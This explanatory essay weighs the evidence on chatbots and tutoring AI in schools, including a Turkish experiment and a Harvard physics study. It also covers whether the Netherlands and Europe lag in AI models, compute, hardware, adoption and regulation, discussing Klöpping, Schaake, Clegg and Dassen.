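Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested part of this disagreement in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. In autumn 2023, they worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a secondary school in Turkey and randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups. In each of four ninety-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, then the pupils practised and took an exam without notes or AI.

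The groups differed only in the help they had while practising. One had the usual textbook and notes. Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The last group had a tutoring version of the same model. The researchers told it to give hints and withhold the answer, and for each problem they gave it the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

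| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Tutoring version | 127 per cent higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI scored 30 points out of 100 on both parts, those with the ordinary chatbot would score about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Many of them had just asked the chatbot for the answer. They did not realise that they had learned less, and pupils with the tutoring version overestimated their exam performance. A school that asked its pupils whether the chatbot helped would therefore get a misleading answer.

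The exam results for the ordinary chatbot support Hermans and van Rooij. Pupils who outsourced the exercise missed the practice and never acquired the skill. This is close to what the theory of deskilling would predict, although Braverman's shoemakers lost a skill they already had. The chatbot also answered correctly only about half the time, and pupils who did not yet understand the topic could not easily spot its mistakes. That fits Hermans's advice to teach the facts first.

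But the tutoring version did no measurable harm, which counts against the idea that AI in the classroom is inherently bad for learning. This supports Klöpping only modestly, because pupils who practised with something close to the AI teacher he imagines did no better in the exam than those with a textbook. The tutor also worked as well as it did partly because human teachers had supplied information about where pupils go wrong.

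Klöpping could reply, with Mollick, that GPT-4 was the worst AI those pupils would ever use. A current model would make far fewer errors in school mathematics, and a better tutor might well raise exam scores. But better models also make it more tempting to copy from an ordinary chatbot, because its answers are now nearly always right. Mollick discusses the Turkish results in his essay *Against 'Brain Damage'* (2025), which the 2026 edition of the Dutch book includes as an extra chapter. He accepts that pupils can use AI as a shortcut and learn less, but argues that it can help when teachers guide its use.

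The experiment did not test Hermans's argument about the relationship with the teacher, because every group had a human teacher. Four sessions at one school are also too few to show what happens to pupils who use a chatbot for years.

### Later and better results

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin and colleagues, provides better evidence for Klöpping. It compares an AI tutor with a good interactive class among 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, which makes his hope plausible. But the lecturers had again built the tutor carefully, with worked solutions. Harvard students are also unusually good at studying alone, and it would be harder to get the same result with thirteen-year-olds who don't want to study.

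Meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, are hard to trust as a way to settle such differences. Pedro De Bruyckere, a Flemish education researcher, writes that he no longer knows which new studies deserve attention. De Bruyckere (2026) notes in *De problemen met al dat onderzoek naar AI en onderwijs* that a Stanford collection of research on AI in schools grew from 818 papers in October 2025 to more than 1,100 a few months later. A new meta-analysis found large benefits, but De Bruyckere (2026) warns in *AI in onderwijs* that the underlying studies are weak and differ too much for firm conclusions. He adds that a journal had already retracted another much-discussed meta-analysis.

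He has more confidence in a new randomised University of Pennsylvania study of teachers who use AI themselves. It found that AI can save teachers time but does not automatically improve pupils' results, as De Bruyckere (2026) explains in *AI in de klas*. An earlier British study had found that teachers could prepare lessons with ChatGPT without a loss of quality. Much may depend on how the saved hours are used. A teacher could spend them talking to pupils about their work, which would strengthen the relationship Hermans wants to protect, or the school could fill them with another class.

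## Whether the Netherlands and Europe are falling behind

Most of the AI that Dutch pupils and office workers use comes from American companies. Whether this means the Netherlands is falling behind depends on whether one looks at building leading AI models, making hardware, using AI widely or setting rules for it. The country does much better at some of these than at others. Klöpping drew a firm conclusion about hardware after visiting China. His views on the other three are harder to establish, because the evidence is mostly the tools he uses and short descriptions of his podcast episodes.

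### Models and computing power

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models, and Chinese companies make the best ones that anyone can download. The podcast covers both countries. Its guests have included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Podric lists an episode of 1 May 2025 about new open-source models from China. Klöpping used Claude, an American model, for his foreword and his website, but that doesn't show whether he thinks Europe should build its own models.

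Europe has its own model makers. The best known is the French company Mistral, in which the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group. The Netherlands also has a public language model, GPT-NL, developed by TNO (a research organisation), the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF (the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research). They trained it on the national supercomputer using only legally obtained texts, and NL Digital Government presents it as a responsible alternative to ChatGPT. It may suit a municipality that wants to know where its model came from, but it does not compete with the strongest American models.

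One reason is computing power, which companies need to train large models and run them for millions of users. According to Daan Juijn, director of research at the Arq Foundation, a think tank that argues for European digital infrastructure, the United States has 70 per cent of the world's computing power, China 15 per cent and Europe 5 per cent (Boekestijn, 2026, *Wat gebeurt er als Europa de snelheid, schaal en impact van AI*). The European Union produces about a sixth of the world's economic output, so its share of computing power is small even for the size of its economy.

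Juijn thinks European policymakers wrongly took DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built a good model cheaply, as proof that a country could get far with little money. He argues that efficiency and computing power reinforce each other, because a company with an efficient method can do even more with more chips. He is also unimpressed by InvestAI, the EU's €200 billion investment plan, which he considers largely a repackaging of existing budgets.

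Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive who now works in venture capital, advises Europe to skip large language models and concentrate on applications and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He thinks Europe has the talent but lacks capital and a unified market. As an investor, he has an interest in where the money for start-ups goes.

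His advice would save Europe a lot of money, but a Dutch company that sells hospital software built on an American model still depends on the supplier's prices and terms. If the supplier withdraws the model, the company has to rebuild its product around another one. Clegg's strategy is therefore much safer if there are several good models to choose from, including some that Europeans can run themselves.

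### What Klöpping concluded in Shenzhen

In the spring of 2026, Klöpping visited Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. According to the description of the 7 May episode of Klöpping and Hage, he came back with the uncomfortable conclusion that the city has changed from a factory into a research and development hub that attracts everything to do with hardware. A venture capitalist also told him about the humanoid-robot start-ups there.

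The robotics figures support the idea that Shenzhen matters, but not that it has stopped being a factory. *Shenzhen Technology Hub*, by the China-market consultancy ChoZan, cites a white paper that puts the output of the city's robot industry at 242.6 billion yuan (roughly €30 billion) in 2025, up more than 20 per cent in a year. Shenzhen made about 194,900 industrial robots, a quarter of China's total, and nearly eight million service robots, 43 per cent of the total. These figures measure production, and research spending or patents would be a better test of his claim.

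The factories also help explain the research. According to ChoZan, development teams in Shenzhen can solve technical problems close to their suppliers. If a robot's hand breaks in a test, for example, engineers can have a new joint made nearby and try again, while a European team may have to wait for the part from China. Europe would therefore struggle to copy Shenzhen by funding laboratories alone.

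An older article in MIT Technology Review had already reached Klöpping's conclusion, describing Shenzhen as a hub that connected innovation and manufacturing and was no longer just a source of cheap imitations. It also described how growing barriers to global trade, an increasingly authoritarian government and the drawbacks of the city's own success threatened its rise. A visitor who talks to investors will probably hear more about the start-ups than about those threats.

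The comparison with Shenzhen also leaves out some hardware. ASML, based in Veldhoven, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and no Chinese company can yet supply a substitute. Europe is weak in robots and data centres, but the companies that make the chips inside them depend on ASML. This gives the Netherlands some influence over who can make advanced chips, although Dutch companies still have to buy the finished chips abroad.

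### How much the Dutch use AI

The claim that the Netherlands is falling behind is weakest for the use of AI. NPO Radio 1's *De toekomst van werken met AI* (2026), in which University of Amsterdam business professor Henk Volberda discussed his *Future of Jobs Report* on 5 December 2026, was introduced with the statement that the Netherlands is ahead in using AI but must implement it better to keep up internationally. The Dutch technology site Techzine similarly reports that the country still leads Europe in AI but has a large gap to close before the next generation of the technology.

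Google warns that the Netherlands is falling behind. It commissioned a study from Implement Consulting Group, which calculated that generative AI could add up to €85 billion, or 9 per cent, to Dutch gross domestic product over ten years. A five-year delay could reduce this to €15–20 billion.

| | Companies that plan to invest in AI automation within five years | Companies that expect generative AI to raise productivity | Workers who use generative AI or expect to within five years |
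|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| Belgium | 46% | 37% | 49% |
| Denmark | 58% | 51% | 43% |
| Luxembourg | 59% | 58% | no figure |
| Norway | no figure | no figure | 44% |

The warning and the high ranking can both be true, partly because the table compares the Netherlands with Europe's digital front-runners. Google places it in the middle of that group, so it can trail Denmark and Belgium and still be well ahead of most of Europe.

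The two claims are also about different things. Volberda's is about how much people use AI now, while most of Google's figures are about what companies plan or expect. An accountant who asks ChatGPT to explain a tax rule already counts as a user, even if the firm has not changed its procedures and has no budget for AI. A country with many such users would score high on use and low on investment. This combination would also fit Volberda's advice to implement AI better.

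Finally, Google's announcement has no date, and five-year plans go out of date quickly in this field. Only 35 per cent of Dutch workers in the study used generative AI or expected to do so within five years. Volberda now expects nearly everyone to work with it within the same period. If he is right, the workers badly underestimated how fast AI would spread, and the companies may have too.

Google sells AI models and the cloud services they run on, so it gains when Dutch companies adopt AI sooner. That is a reason to look closely at the €85 billion, though not to dismiss the survey. The figure is the upper end of the estimate, and the delay is a scenario that the researchers chose and nobody is proposing. Timing also explains part of the difference, because if the Netherlands followed the same path five years late, some of the growth would come after the ten-year period and would not be counted.

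The estimate also depends on adoption making companies more productive. In the survey of executives that Inklaar cites, most firms that used AI had seen no productivity gain so far. As a remedy, Google proposes that government and business invest together in knowledge and retraining, which would be useful whichever supplier the Dutch chose.

### Free AI for everyone

On 28 May 2026, Klöpping and Hage asked whether all Dutch people should get AI for free, which would be a much more direct way to increase its use. They were probably responding to a deal that OpenAI (2026) had announced with the government of Malta twelve days earlier, to offer ChatGPT Plus, its paid subscription, to all Maltese citizens. OpenAI compared AI to electricity, as something that should be available to everyone who needs it.

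A Dutch scheme could work like Malta's. Residents there take an AI literacy course that the University of Malta developed, and then get the subscription free for one year, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026). They can choose Microsoft's Copilot instead, according to heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*.

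The Netherlands has about thirty times as many inhabitants as Malta, so the same offer could be expensive. Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus* values a subscription at around €240 a year. For 18 million people, that would be €4.3 billion, more than three times what ASML invested in Mistral. If a quarter of the population completed the course, it would cost about €1.1 billion. These are list prices, and a government buying millions of subscriptions can expect a substantial discount. But the cost would recur every year unless people started paying for themselves after the free year, in which case the state would have recruited customers for OpenAI or Microsoft.

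A discussion from February 2026 suggests that Klöpping has some sympathy for the idea. Anthropic had made an ad mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people while OpenAI serves the masses. According to the show notes on Apple Podcasts, Klöpping and Hage struggled with both sides but thought Altman had a point about access. Klöpping could agree that AI should be accessible without wanting the state to pay for it.

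The best argument for the scheme is fairness. Someone who can spend €20 a month gets a better model than someone who can't, and the difference may matter more as employers come to expect AI skills. But people can already use basic versions for free, and Dutch use is high. The course might do more good than the subscription, because it would reach people who have never learned what AI gets wrong. The government could offer the course alone for much less money. Neither would do much to improve how well organisations implement AI, which is the problem Volberda describes.

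### European rules

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses. For high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, it requires good data, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Makers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, also have separate duties. For example, they must have a policy for complying with European copyright law. Hugenholtz (2026), in *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht*, examines how far this duty might reach beyond Europe. By setting conditions for access to its market, the EU can influence models built elsewhere.

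Klöpping and Hage made a bonus episode about the Act, but its listing contains no opinion on the law, so calling him a critic or a defender of it would be a guess. Other people's objections are easier to test against the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

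The delay partly addresses the complaint, described in ESCP's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), that companies need more time and that compliance is expensive. A firm that sells recruitment software gained sixteen months, but it will still have to pay for the documentation. Clegg called the Act a "dog's dinner" that the EU designed before ChatGPT existed, and moving the dates does not change the design. The Omnibus addresses Klöpping's objection for now if he objects to the cost of preparing, but not if he thinks the rules are wrong or too weak.

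The dates also show that the Act can explain only a little of Europe's lag. The Omnibus came into force six days before the first high-risk duties were due, so companies have never had to comply with them. Some investors may have stayed away because they expected trouble, but Europe was already short of data centres and capital. Clegg, who dislikes the Act, also puts the shortage of capital and the fragmented market first among the causes.

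The difference from the United States may be getting smaller too. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, argues that Americans are getting similar protections through the courts and state laws. She has an obvious interest in defending European law, and whether a company prefers one European rulebook or fifty American ones may depend on what they require. Virkkunen is also simplifying the European rulebook, while the EU's AI Office is still working out the rules for the most powerful models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #114* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the office proposed requirements for the independent experts who evaluate those models.

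### Klöpping and Marietje Schaake

Marietje Schaake came on the podcast on 21 May 2026 to talk about the power of AI. She is a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, now at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, and wrote *The Tech Coup*. The title refers to her claim that democratic politicians can no longer oversee, regulate or even see into the systems that big technology companies build and sell. An episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe connects this with how governments have lost knowledge and confidence over decades. Earlier that month, Klonick, Frazier and Schaake (2026) discussed the American approach to AI from a European perspective in *Scaling Laws*.

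Judging by what each has published elsewhere, Klöpping and Schaake agree that the companies' power is a problem. Klöpping lists it among several reasons for pessimism in the foreword to *Co-Intelligence*, but his main advice is to use AI every day. Schaake considers it the central problem and wants governments to regain control. An individual can act on both views by using Claude and voting for stricter rules, but this is harder for a government, because every ministry that builds its work around an American product makes that product harder to give up.

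Klöpping is also wary of some criticism of the industry. In February, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman attacked OpenAI in a viral video about issues ranging from mental health problems to pornography in ChatGPT. Klöpping saw it as a sign of much more "AI populism" to come, according to the show notes. Bregman ended by advising people to switch to Gemini or Claude, but Google and Anthropic make those, so switching would leave Europe just as dependent on American companies.

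### Faster adoption or less dependence

*Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (IO+, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants to speed up the use of AI in health care, manufacturing, agriculture and transport. This plan is based on the assumption that Europe's main problem is using too little AI. Laurens Dassen, a member of the Dutch parliament for the pro-European party Volt, thinks the main problem is dependence on private American companies. In his 2026 policy proposal to parliament, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, he asks the government to use only European AI, contribute to the EU's plan for "gigafactories" with large amounts of computing power, and press for a stricter AI Act.

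He also wants public investment funds to take risks without having to earn all their money back. This addresses the shortage of capital that Clegg complains about, although the two disagree about regulation. To use the Dutch position in hardware, Dassen wants scientists and companies such as ASML to explore building checks into AI chips, so that governments can verify where and how people use them. That would give the Netherlands a role in enforcing international agreements even if it never builds a leading model.

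According to the letter in Vrij Nederland, alarming commentary spoils government policy, but Dassen thinks parliament hardly deals with AI. He counts around 25 motions a year on the subject, just over half a per cent of the total. By May 2026, 40 of the motions he counted were mainly about AI's opportunities and 29 expressed concern. Only eight called for regulation, and seven called for less of it.

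If the best European model is worse than the best American one, his rule about European AI would give civil servants a worse tool, and some would use ChatGPT on their own phones anyway. The rule could still be worthwhile if guaranteed government orders gave companies such as Mistral the income to improve. It would do the least harm where people need a specialised system. Dassen himself points out that most of AI's benefits to society, such as finding new medicines or running an energy network efficiently, come from systems built for one purpose. A European company can build a good specialised system without having the world's best chatbot, and the Commission's four sectors have many uses for such systems.

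With general chatbots, it is harder to avoid choosing between the two remedies. A Dutch copy of Malta's scheme would give millions of people access to AI within a year, but under Dassen's rule the government could not buy ChatGPT or Copilot for it. The government would have to offer a European model such as Mistral's and persuade people to use it instead of the free version of ChatGPT they already have.
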